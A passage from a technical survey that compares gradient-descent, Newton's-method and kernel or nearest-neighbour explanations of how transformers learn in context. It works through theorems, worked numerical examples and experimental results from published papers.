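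| Ahn and colleagues | 2, restricted and symmetric | $I$ | Linear, weights with covariance $I$ | Two steps with a step size for each feature, global minimum under the restriction |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number, restricted | $\Sigma$ | Linear, weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | One preconditioned step per layer, critical point |
| Mahankali and colleagues | 1 | $I$ | Linear, weights with covariance $I$ | One plain step, global minimum |
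| Mahankali and colleagues | 1 | $\Sigma$ | Linear, weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | One preconditioned step, global minimum |
| Mahankali and colleagues | 1 | $I$ | Nonlinear, with no preferred direction | One plain step, global minimum |

Preconditioned GD replaces the single step size with a matrix, so it can take longer steps in some directions than in others. In Ahn and colleagues' one-layer result, the step size in a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ is

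$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

This is close to $1/\lambda_i$ when there are many demonstrations, which evens out progress across directions, but the second term makes every step smaller when there are few. If all $d$ features have variance 1, the formula reduces to $N/(N+d+1)$. For ten features, that is 0.48 with ten demonstrations and 0.90 with a hundred. The matrix is fitted to the training distribution and stays the same for every prompt.

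Mahankali and colleagues explain why the optimal layer performs one GD step rather than a better algorithm. They show that the layer's loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge-regression solution. Training therefore moves the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires a matrix inverse, and a single linear-attention layer can only add and multiply its inputs, so the closest it can get is one GD step.

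Even when the labels come from a neural network with random weights, the best linear-attention layer still takes one GD step on a linear-regression loss, because it cannot use the nonlinear structure. GD in these theorems therefore results mostly from the layer's limits, and it would be risky to expect the same from a network with dozens of layers.

Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that training a single layer reaches the minimum in the idealised case of infinitely small steps. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues found only critical points, where the training loss is flat. Their three-layer experiments ended near such points with a loss close to zero, which suggests that these points might be global minima.

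### Gradient descent or Newton's method

For transformers with enough layers to do better than one step of GD, Newton's method is a serious alternative explanation. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers approach the least-squares solution much faster than GD would, and at about the speed of Newton's method.

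With $S=\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, the least-squares weights are $S^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$ whenever the inverse exists. Iterative Newton approximates the inverse by a sequence of matrices,

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k .$$

With a single feature, $S$ and $M_k$ are plain numbers, and $r_k=1-M_kS$ measures how far $M_k$ is from the inverse. Substituting the update gives $r_{k+1}=r_k^2$, so each Newton iteration squares the error, while each GD step multiplies its error by a constant. If both start at 0.75 and GD's constant is also 0.75, five Newton iterations reduce the error to 0.0001, and GD needs 31 steps. Each additional Newton iteration roughly doubles the number of GD steps needed to reach the same error.

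With several features, GD has a further handicap. Its step size must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which makes progress slow in the flattest direction. In the film-review example with $\eta=0.2$, each step removes 65% of the remaining error in the weight on praise but only 25% of the error in the weight on complaint. The condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, measures this imbalance. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the two methods need numbers of steps of order

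$$\text{GD: }\kappa\log\frac1\epsilon,\qquad\text{Iterative Newton: }\log\kappa+\log\log\frac1\epsilon .$$

Fu and colleagues used these rates to compare the methods with a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on prompts with 20 features and up to 40 demonstrations. They trained a separate output stage for each layer to read off its prediction. For each layer, they found the number of GD steps, and the number of Newton iterations, whose errors were most similar to the layer's.

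From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of GD steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially over these layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. On data with a condition number of 100, the transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while GD took 2,000 steps to converge. A fixed preconditioner of the kind in Ahn and colleagues' theorem could not have helped, because the stretched directions were different in every prompt.

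This seems to me strong evidence against one plain GD step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because a convergence rate describes how fast the error falls, not which operations reduce it. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also kept pace with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates "some second-order method". They prove that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations. But their construction performs one iteration per layer and replaces the softmax with a different activation, so the trained network, which progresses at a rate of three iterations per layer, must be doing something else.

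The two camps are also less distinct than their names suggest. GD++ already uses the matrix $XX^{\top}$, which equals $S$, to correct for curvature. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found a variant of GD that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. The experiments do establish that deep trained transformers exploit the correlations among the demonstrations' inputs, which plain GD uses only slowly.

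### Context as a change of weights

A different line of work looks for a change in the weights of any transformer block that would have the same effect as the prompt. In *Learning without training*, Dherin and colleagues found that a change with exactly the same effect exists, except in degenerate cases.

For example, suppose attention outputs a single number, which the feed-forward network multiplies by a weight of 10. If that number is 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them, the result with demonstrations is $10\times3=30$. Without them, a weight of 15 would give the same result, $15\times2=30$. The demonstrations therefore have the same effect here as changing the weight from 10 to 15, although the stored weight is still 10.

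For vectors, let $a$ be the output of attention without the demonstrations, $a_C$ the output with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. The smallest suitable change is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $\Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a)$ and therefore $(W+\Delta W)\,a=W a_C$. It is a matrix of rank one, meaning that it acts on only one direction of its input.

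Later papers have extended the identity to realistic architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position, later blocks and layer normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) tests the identity on Google's Gemma 3 language models with 1 and 4 billion weights. In one example, replacing the prompt with a change to the weights left the models' next-token scores almost exactly the same, provided that the researchers recomputed the change for every token.

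*Learning without training* also describes changes in the implied weights as gradient descent. As the context grows token by token, the weights form a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2,\dots$, and each change $G_i=W_{i+1}-W_i$ is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $L_i(W)=-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)/h$. Any sequence can be written this way, so the form alone is not evidence of learning. If a share price moves from 3 to 7 to 5, each move is a gradient step on a straight-line loss with a slope chosen to match. Because the slope is calculated from the move, it doesn't explain why the price moved. A straight-line loss also has no minimum for the descent to converge to.

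The paper itself calls the GD form "an algebraic consequence". The identity holds for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no task. It also holds if a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time without attention, replaces the attention layer. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other weight changes would produce the same output. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) derives the kernel-model reading of softmax attention mentioned in the previous section. Its loss is also linear in the weights and has no minimum.

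Another difference from fitting a model is that $\Delta W$ depends on the query, whereas the same $w_1$ serves every query in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. $\Delta W$ contains $a$ and $a_C$, which vary with the query, so each new query needs a new change. In a one-layer regression model, *Learning without training* approximated these changes with a single fixed change, fitted to the changes for up to 100 queries.

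Showing that a network minimises a loss requires specifying the loss in advance, in terms of the demonstrations' labels, and then showing that the network's implied model reduces it. The same paper does this in a limited setting. With linear attention and suitable weights, the implied change becomes one GD step on the squared loss. For a softmax transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the implied changes with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Both reduced the test error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions. Unlike the identity, which must hold, this comparison could have failed, so its result is informative.

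### From regression prompts to language models

Three assumptions separate most of these results from the models people use. One is linear attention, which the exact constructions rely on. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one-step GD. Two heads can come close because $e^{z}\approx1+z$ for small scores, so subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the constant and leaves approximately linear attention. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies multi-layer softmax transformers and classification.

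The constructions also place each input and its label in one token. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, points out that linear attention needs these specially designed inputs because it can combine matrices only in restricted ways. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate tokens in a two-layer network, the first layer learned to copy each label next to its input and the second learned to take a GD step. The network matched one GD step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. A film review spans many tokens even without its label, so a language model would have to assemble the input first.

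The networks of Akyürek and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues avoid both of these problems but share the third: they were trained only on regression prompts. For noise-free prompts with enough demonstrations, least squares gives the exact answer, so any network that trains well must end up close to it. Training on ordinary text does not directly push a model towards least squares. Dai and colleagues argue that pretrained language models nevertheless do something like GD, but Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) dispute this.

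## Where the two accounts coincide and where they predict different answers

One-step gradient descent, like nearest-neighbour prediction, is a vote among the demonstrations, so the two predict different answers on fewer prompts than their names suggest.

### One step of gradient descent as a vote

The one-step gradient-descent prediction derived in the previous section, $\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$, weights each label by the dot product of its input with the query. The dot product measures similarity, so the formula can also be read as a similarity-weighted vote, and the two accounts coincide exactly here.

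This vote weights each demonstration by its dot product with the query, which is an unusual measure of similarity. The dot product can be negative, in which case a demonstration labelled positive counts towards "negative". Its magnitude also grows with the length of the vectors, so the most influential demonstration may be far from the query. A Gaussian kernel, by contrast, is always positive and falls with distance.

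Gradient descent can use a Gaussian kernel too. Kernel GD fits a linear model to transformed inputs $\varphi(x)$ instead of $x$, and a kernel is a similarity function that equals the dot product of two transformed inputs, $K(x,x')=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$. One step from zero then predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,K(x_i,x_q).$$

Functional gradient descent does not require computing $\varphi$, which has infinitely many components for the Gaussian kernel. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) shows that non-linear transformers can carry out its steps, and presents evidence that training leads them to do so.

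The Nadaraya-Watson estimator divides the same sum by $\sum_i K(x_i,x_q)$. For a Gaussian kernel this total is positive, so with labels of +1 and −1 the division doesn't change the sign. If a kernel vote and one step of kernel GD from zero use the same kernel, they therefore give every query the same label, and an experiment that records only labels can't distinguish them.

### Cross-entropy and softmax attention

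Language models choose among many possible tokens, and they train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, worked out what one step of GD predicts in that setting. With $C$ classes, the label $y_i$ becomes a list of $C$ numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A weight matrix $W$ gives each class a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the loss on one demonstration is

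$$\nabla_W L=x_i\,(p_i-y_i)^{\top}.$$

At $W=0$ every class has probability $1/C$. After one step, the class scores for the query are

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\Big)(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

The $1/C$ term adds the same amount to every class, which doesn't change the softmax output. The remaining term is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x_q)$, so each class's score is proportional to the sum of the dot products between the query and that class's demonstrations. Linear attention can compute this sum.

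The result depends on starting from zero, which Dragutinović and colleagues equate with having no prior knowledge of the classes. A model with prior knowledge would start from unequal probabilities, so its first step would give more weight to demonstrations whose labels had lower initial probabilities.

For softmax attention they assume that all inputs have length one, on the grounds that most transformers normalise their activations. The attention weights are then Gaussian kernel weights. If $K_i$ stands for $K(x_i,x_q)$ and $s$ for a learned constant that scales the layer's output, the class scores are

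$$s\,\frac{\sum_i y_iK_i}{\sum_j K_j}=\frac{\eta(x_q)}{N}\sum_i y_iK_i,\qquad \eta(x_q)=\frac{sN}{\sum_j K_j}.$$

The left side is a kernel vote multiplied by $s$. The right side is one step of kernel gradient descent with a learning rate that depends on the demonstrations and the query. Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate. It is small when many demonstrations lie near the query and large when few do.

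Whether $\sum_j K_j$ normalises a vote or sets a learning rate is a matter of description. The GD description is a little strained, because one normally chooses the learning rate for a classifier before seeing the query. Here each query gets its own rate, so no single fitted model applies to all queries. Dragutinović and colleagues write that the adaptive rate evokes "some of the flavor of non-parametric algorithms", the family that includes kNN.

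### What the trained layers learned

A synthetic task tested whether training produces these formulas. Every prompt had its own classes. Each class was a random direction on the unit sphere, and each input belonged to the class with the nearest direction. The classes had equally many demonstrations, so a layer could not improve its predictions by favouring the most common label. The main comparison used 5 classes, 100 demonstrations and 5 dimensions. Each model was a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network.

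Dragutinović and colleagues compared the trained linear layer with one-step GD at the best learning rate, and the trained softmax layer with the formula above at the best kernel width and $s$. On 512 test prompts, each layer and its formula had nearly the same loss, probability for the correct class and overall uncertainty. In three dimensions, they also read the two constants off the trained softmax weights, getting $s\approx7.15$ and a scale that corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.30. The formula reproduced the layer's predictions with these constants but not with slightly different ones. The match was looser in ten dimensions, which they attributed to unfinished training.

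This is good evidence that the layer computes the formula, internally as well as in its outputs. But it can't show that the layer does gradient descent rather than voting, because the same formula describes both.

They then separated the two advantages that softmax attention has over linear attention:

| Model | Kernel width fits the task | Learning rate adapts to the query | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
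| Linear attention | No | No | Clearly worse than full softmax attention |
| Softmax attention, width fixed at 1 | No | Yes | Adaptive rate helps little |
| One-step kernel GD | Yes | No | Almost as accurate as full softmax attention, but higher loss |
| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Best overall |

The near-tie in accuracy follows from the algebra. For a given width, the learning rate multiplies every class's score by the same positive number, so it changes the confidence of a prediction but not which class scores highest. A fixed rate has to compromise between crowded and sparse parts of the input space. In two dimensions, the best rate for queries in the densest part of a prompt differed from the best rate for queries in the sparsest part. Crowded regions tend to be where several classes meet, so lower confidence is more appropriate there.

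Linear attention did badly on classes that occupied small, dense regions. Even when the demonstrations included the query itself, many fairly similar inputs with another label could outweigh that exact match.

Most softmax layers learned a strategy that Dragutinović and colleagues call selection, in which the layer attends to similar demonstrations and copies their labels. Some instead learned elimination, in which the layer attends to the least similar demonstrations and subtracts their labels. Elimination was more common when there were few classes, which makes sense because ruling out one of two labels leaves only the other. Neither account, in its plain form, predicts elimination. Attention weights therefore can't always be read as votes, since in a layer that uses elimination, heavy attention to a positive demonstration counts towards "negative".

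The match with kernel GD can also weaken during training. When the training prompts reused only 16 sets of class directions and the model had a feed-forward network, its attention weights resembled the construction at first. Later in training, the model increasingly memorised the 16 sets, and its weights no longer fitted the construction.

### Four demonstrations and three queries

A small example shows how much the methods' answers can differ. Three positive demonstrations lie at (1, 1) and one negative demonstration lies at (1, 0). The queries are A at (1, 0.2), B at (3, 1.2) and C at (−1, 0). The linear models have no constant term, so their total is $w\cdot x$.

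| Query | Squared distance to positives | Squared distance to negative | Dot product with positives | Dot product with negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B (3, 1.2) | 4.04 | 5.44 | 4.2 | 3 |
| C (−1, 0) | 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

1-NN copies the label of the nearest demonstration, which gives negative, positive and negative for the three queries. An equal vote of all four demonstrations gives "positive" by three to one on every query.

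For a kernel vote, let each demonstration at distance $d$ have weight $\exp(-d^2/c)$, where $c=2h^2$ in terms of the kernel width. The three positive demonstrations together have three times the weight of one:

| Query | Positives, $c=1$ | Negative, $c=1$ | Positives, $c=0.2$ | Negative, $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3e^{-0.64}=1.58$ | $e^{-0.04}=0.96$ | $3e^{-3.2}=0.12$ | $e^{-0.2}=0.82$ |
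| B | $3e^{-4.04}=0.053$ | $e^{-5.44}=0.004$ | $3e^{-20.2}=5.1\times10^{-9}$ | $e^{-27.2}=1.5\times10^{-12}$ |
| C | $3e^{-5}=0.0202$ | $e^{-4}=0.0183$ | $3e^{-25}=4.2\times10^{-11}$ | $e^{-20}=2.1\times10^{-9}$ |

The wider kernel gives the same labels as the equal vote, though only by a small margin for C, and the narrower kernel gives the same labels as 1-NN.

One-step GD multiplies each input by its label and adds the results, $3\times(1,1)-(1,0)=(2,3)$, so $w_1=\frac{\eta}{4}(2,3)$. The predictions are $0.65\eta$ for A, $2.4\eta$ for B and $-0.5\eta$ for C. All four demonstrations have a negative dot product with C, so the three positive ones move its prediction towards "negative".

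A converged linear classifier behaves differently again. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear model without a constant can separate the classes, GD on the unpenalised logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction, which is that of the shortest $w$ satisfying $y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge1$ on every demonstration. Here the conditions are $w_1+w_2\ge1$ and $-w_1\ge1$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are now the two entries of $w$, and the shortest solution is $w=(-1,2)$. The totals are $-1+0.4=-0.6$ for A, $-3+2.4=-0.6$ for B and $+1$ for C. Least squares gives the same vector, because $(-1,2)$ fits all four labels exactly.

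| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | − | + | − |
| Equal vote of all four | + | + | + |
| Kernel vote, $c=1$ | + | + | + |
| Kernel vote, $c=0.2$ | − | + | − |
| One-step GD | + | + | − |
| Converged linear classifier | − | − | + |

B distinguishes the converged classifier from every Gaussian kernel vote. The positive demonstrations are both nearer to B and more numerous, so the vote is positive at every kernel width. One-step GD is harder to distinguish from a kernel vote. The vote is positive for A when $c$ exceeds $0.6/\ln3\approx0.55$, and for C when $c$ exceeds $1/\ln3\approx0.91$. Between those values, the vote gives +, +, − for A, B and C, as one-step GD does.

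The example also depends on leaving out a constant term and a penalty on large weights. With a constant term, the max-margin boundary is the horizontal line halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 0). That is also the 1-NN boundary, so the two methods would agree on every query. With a weight penalty, minimising the summed logistic loss plus $\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives roughly $w=(0.23,0.79)$, which produces the same three labels as one-step GD even though the fit has fully converged. Soudry and colleagues also report that gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly, so stopping early can have a similar effect.

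Softmax attention on the raw inputs would not reproduce the Gaussian votes, because (1, 1) is a longer vector than (1, 0). The dot products favour the positive demonstrations for A and B and tie for C, so attention predicts "positive" for all three at every temperature. Craig and Tibshirani describe this distortion from unequal lengths, and also note that dot-product weights, unlike Gaussian ones, change when all the points shift by the same amount.

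### What happens after the first step

From the second step on, the demonstrations affect one another. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, write GD on the squared loss as an update of the predictions. If $f_t(x)$ is the prediction after $t$ steps, then

$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

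The term in brackets is the residual error, which replaced the label in the stacked layers described in the previous section. A demonstration's influence now depends on how well the other demonstrations already predict its label.

With $\eta=0.4$, the worked example develops as follows:

| Steps | $w$ | Residual, each positive | Residual, negative | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.26 | 0.96 | −0.20 |
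| 8 | (−0.04, 0.86) | 0.17 | −0.96 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 13 | (−0.24, 1.10) | 0.14 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 28 | (−0.62, 1.55) | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.003 | 0.62 |
| Limit | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The first step follows the majority and increases the error on the negative demonstration. But it also halves the residuals of the positive ones, so the negative demonstration gradually gains influence. C changes sign at step 8, A at step 13 and B at step 28. From step 8 to step 12 the labels are +, +, +, as in an equal vote, although the computation is very different.

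The least-squares prediction, like a vote, is a weighted sum of labels, as *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) points out. Each label's weight is $x_q^{\top}S^{-1}x_i$, where $S=\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}$ includes all the inputs. In the worked example, for a query $(u,v)$, the negative demonstration has weight $u-v$ and the positives share a total weight of $v$ equally. For B these weights are 1.8 and 1.2, so the single negative demonstration outweighs three positive ones that are nearer.

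The better dividing line is whether one demonstration's pull depends on the others. In a kernel vote it does not, apart from the common divisor. In many-step GD it does, through the residuals. (In kNN with $k>1$ it also does, but through the ranking by distance.)

Correlations with attention weights may miss this distinction. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions of five features that depended on only two directions, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. A closer match to least squares should appear on this task, but the last layer's attention scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the least-squares weights restricted to those two directions and 0.64 with a Gaussian kernel restricted in the same way. On non-linear functions, the Gaussian kernel had a clearly higher correlation than least squares, 0.76 against 0.51.

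Softmax attention can also implement residual-driven learning. In the construction of *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, the last token stores a weight vector $\theta$, and each layer gives demonstration $i$ an attention weight proportional to $\exp(-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)$. This attention weight is larger the worse the current $\theta$ fits the demonstration, and it does not depend on the demonstration's similarity to the query. Each layer then performs one GD step on an exponential loss, with the gradient divided by the loss.

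In the worked example, with a step size of 1 and $\theta$ starting at zero, the first layer gives all four demonstrations equal weight, which moves $\theta$ to (0.5, 0.75). In the second layer, the negative demonstration gets 66% of the attention and each positive one gets 11%. With more layers, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the max-margin solution, and after about 20 layers the three labels are −, −, +. So softmax attention by itself is not evidence for the nearest-neighbour account, because whether it supports that account depends on which vectors it compares.

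Ren and Liu's gradient-descent reading of a single softmax layer involves no residuals. Their loss is linear, so a second step would add the same sum again. This form of the gradient-descent account makes no predictions about labels beyond those of a kernel vote.

### Changes to a prompt that could separate the accounts

The table shows how five changes affect the predicted labels. The last column assumes logistic regression with no penalty or constant term, fitted to demonstrations whose classes it can separate.

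| Change | 1-NN | Gaussian kernel vote | One-step linear GD | Converged linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a demonstration | None | Its label gains weight | Its label gains weight | None |
| Add a demonstration far from the query | None | Almost none | Can be large, and grows with the length of its input | None if already on the correct side with enough margin |
| Move the query far from all demonstrations | Copies the nearest label | Approaches 1-NN | Follows a linear trend | Follows a linear trend, often a different one |
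| Add a demonstration that the fitted model already predicts | Matters if it is the nearest | Counts by similarity | Counts in full | None |
| Reorder the demonstrations | None | None | None | None, unless a mask hides later demonstrations |

Removing two of the three copies of the demonstration at (1, 1) changes no predictions by 1-NN or the converged classifier. The kernel vote then agrees with 1-NN at every width, and the one-step sum becomes (0, 1), which gives no prediction for C. Copies can affect a converged fit if labels conflict or the weights are penalized, so a test needs clean, separable demonstrations.

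**Distant demonstrations.** Suppose we add a negative demonstration at (10, 0) to the prompt. The one-step sum changes from (2, 3) to (−8, 3), which reverses all three predictions. 1-NN and both kernel votes give the same labels as before. Logistic regression also keeps its labels, because $w=(-1,2)$ already gives the new point a score of −10. Under least squares, −10 is a large error for a target of −1, so the weights move to about (−0.11, 1.11) and all three queries are labelled positive. The choice of loss therefore matters as much as the number of steps. If a model normalises its inputs to the same length, much of this effect disappears.

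The two accounts extrapolate differently. A linear model without a constant term gives the same label to every point along a ray from the origin, and the opposite label to every point on the opposite ray. Far from the data, a Gaussian-weighted vote comes to depend on the nearest demonstration alone, because even small differences in distance produce very large ratios between the weights.

If we add a demonstration at C itself, labelled "positive", 1-NN copies that label and both kernel votes also label C positive. The converged classifier, which already predicted $+1$ at C, doesn't change. The one-step sum becomes (1, 3), so one-step GD still labels C negative, even though the prompt contains the correct answer. Dragutinović and colleagues observed this weakness in linear attention.

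Only many-step GD predicts that a repeated or already fitted demonstration loses its influence because the residual has vanished. 1-NN also ignores copies, but not a fitted demonstration that is nearest to the query. The effects of distance and extrapolation appear after a single step and depend mainly on the kind of similarity. A model can combine the two properties in other ways. Kernel GD with a Gaussian kernel, run until it fits all four original demonstrations, gives A, B and C the same labels as 1-NN at any width. Locally weighted regression, which Craig and Tibshirani discuss as a relative of attention, fits a new linear model for each query and gives nearby examples more weight, so a model that worked this way would look local on one test and linear on another.

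Neither a kNN vote nor ordinary gradient descent (GD) on all the demonstrations at once depends on the order of the demonstrations. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues against the GD account on the grounds that the in-context predictions of the language model LLaMa-7B change when the demonstrations are rearranged. This counts against standard GD, but it counts equally against plain kNN, so it doesn't favour either account.

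Order can matter in one version of many-step GD. A language model's causal mask makes each position compute its residual from a different set of examples. Ding and colleagues proved that stacked linear-attention layers with this mask converge to the result of online GD, which processes the examples one at a time. That result need not approach the least-squares solution, even with unlimited demonstrations. A single layer shows no order effect because the query still attends to every original label.

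In the worked example, their equations give $w=(-1,0.5)$ in the limit of many layers if the negative demonstration comes last, and $w=(0,1)$ if it comes first. The first vector labels A and B negative, and the second labels them positive. Online GD of this kind always fits the last demonstration exactly, but sometimes fits earlier ones worse as a result. With the negative demonstration last, the model mislabels all three positives. Online GD of this kind therefore predicts a bias towards recent examples, which is a more specific prediction than order sensitivity. But a language model also encodes the position of each token, so a similarity vote could favour recent demonstrations too.

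## Which algorithm small transformers learn when trained on synthetic tasks

Researchers who generate their own training prompts can work out the best predictor for those prompts and run every candidate method on the same demonstrations. Transformers trained on such prompts have learned something close to least squares, an exact version of 1-NN, or one of several other methods, depending mostly on the training tasks.

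### Linear functions and three baselines

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 features. For each prompt, they drew a new weight vector $w$ and new inputs from a Gaussian distribution, and computed noise-free labels $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The model predicted each label from its input and the preceding input-label pairs. They trained it to reduce squared error for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step.

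They compared it with least squares, unweighted 3-NN, and a method they call averaging, which uses the mean of $y_i x_i$ as its weight vector. Averaging is one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1.

The errors below are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The last two rows are expected values, given for these inputs by $(d+1)/N$ and $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $d=20$ is the number of features.

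| Predictor | Error, 20 demonstrations | Error, 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Averaging | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| One-step GD, best step size | 0.51 | 0.34 |

No choice of step size brings one-step GD anywhere near the transformer. 3-NN was also far worse.

Of least squares, averaging and 1-NN, only least squares fits the transformer's results on two special kinds of query. If the query is perpendicular to every demonstration, the prompt contains no information about its label. Least squares and averaging both predict zero, while 1-NN copies an unrelated label, which doubles the expected error. The transformer predicted close to zero. If the query repeats a demonstration, least squares and 1-NN are exact but averaging is not. The transformer's error in this case was 0.001 with ten demonstrations.

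In another test, each feature had the same sign in all the demonstrations, while the query's signs were random, so the query usually lay in a different region from the demonstrations. The transformer's error with 40 demonstrations rose only to 0.004, which Garg and colleagues took as evidence against any variant of nearest-neighbour search.

The transformer stops matching least squares when all the inputs are tripled in size. This scaling makes no difference to least squares on noise-free data, but it raised the transformer's error to 0.58. The model seems to have learned an approximation that works for inputs of roughly the same size as those in its training data.

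The transformer had not simply memorised the training functions. It was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and using the closest of them would still give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did almost as well as the original, although the closest of those would give an error of about 0.5.

### The same architecture with other training functions

Garg and colleagues then tried the same architecture on other functions. When only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, the transformer's error with ten demonstrations was 0.09. Lasso, a regression method that favours weights of zero, had an error of 0.08, and least squares would have an expected error of 0.5. For decision trees, the transformer's error was 0.12 with 100 demonstrations. The best standard tree-learning method they tried had an error of 0.31, even with the inputs simplified to help it.

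A transformer trained on functions computed by two-layer neural networks had an error of 0.17 on such functions after 100 demonstrations, the same as a network of that design trained on the demonstrations with a variant of gradient descent. The transformer was also tested on prompts from linear functions, which were not in its training data. With 20 demonstrations, its error was 0.34, close to the 0.37 of a two-layer network trained on the same prompt. A transformer trained on linear functions had an error of 0.02. So on linear prompts, the transformer trained on linear functions performed much like least squares, while the one trained on two-layer networks performed much like a neural network fitted by gradient descent.

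### Boolean functions

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the same approach for functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. A conjunction returns 1 only if several conditions all hold, such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". A majority function returns 1 if most bits in a hidden subset are 1. An integer halfspace compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of bits in a hidden subset are 1. In Parity-(10,2), the hidden subset is two of the ten bits.

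The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last query of each prompt.

| Task | Bits | Demonstrations | Averaging | Nearest neighbours | Neural network trained by GD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 69 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Majority | 28 | 99 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Integer halfspace | 20 | 69 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Parity-(10,2) | 10 | 139 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
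| Nearest-neighbour task | 10 | 99 | 66.6 | 100.0 | not given | 100.0 |

Averaging is the same method as before. The paper doesn't give $k$ for its nearest-neighbour baseline, but its score of 100% on the nearest-neighbour task, where each label comes from the single most similar input, suggests $k = 1$.

Of 1-NN and one-step gradient descent, one does better on conjunctions and the other on majority functions, but the transformer beats both on each task. This is evidence against either baseline as a description of what the transformer learned. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because the table has no linear classifier trained to convergence, and a linear classifier can represent conjunctions, majorities and halfspaces exactly. The table instead includes a network with a hidden layer, which beats the transformer on halfspaces and loses to it on conjunctions.

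For conjunctions, the transformer needed about as many demonstrations as a classic algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible condition and crosses out those that a positive example violates. For instance, if 1010 and 1000 are both positive, the remaining conditions are that bit 1 is 1, bit 2 is 0 and bit 4 is 0. This procedure uses neither similarity nor gradients. The only evidence that the transformer does something like it is a match in accuracy, but this shows that the nearest-neighbour and gradient-descent accounts aren't the only possibilities.

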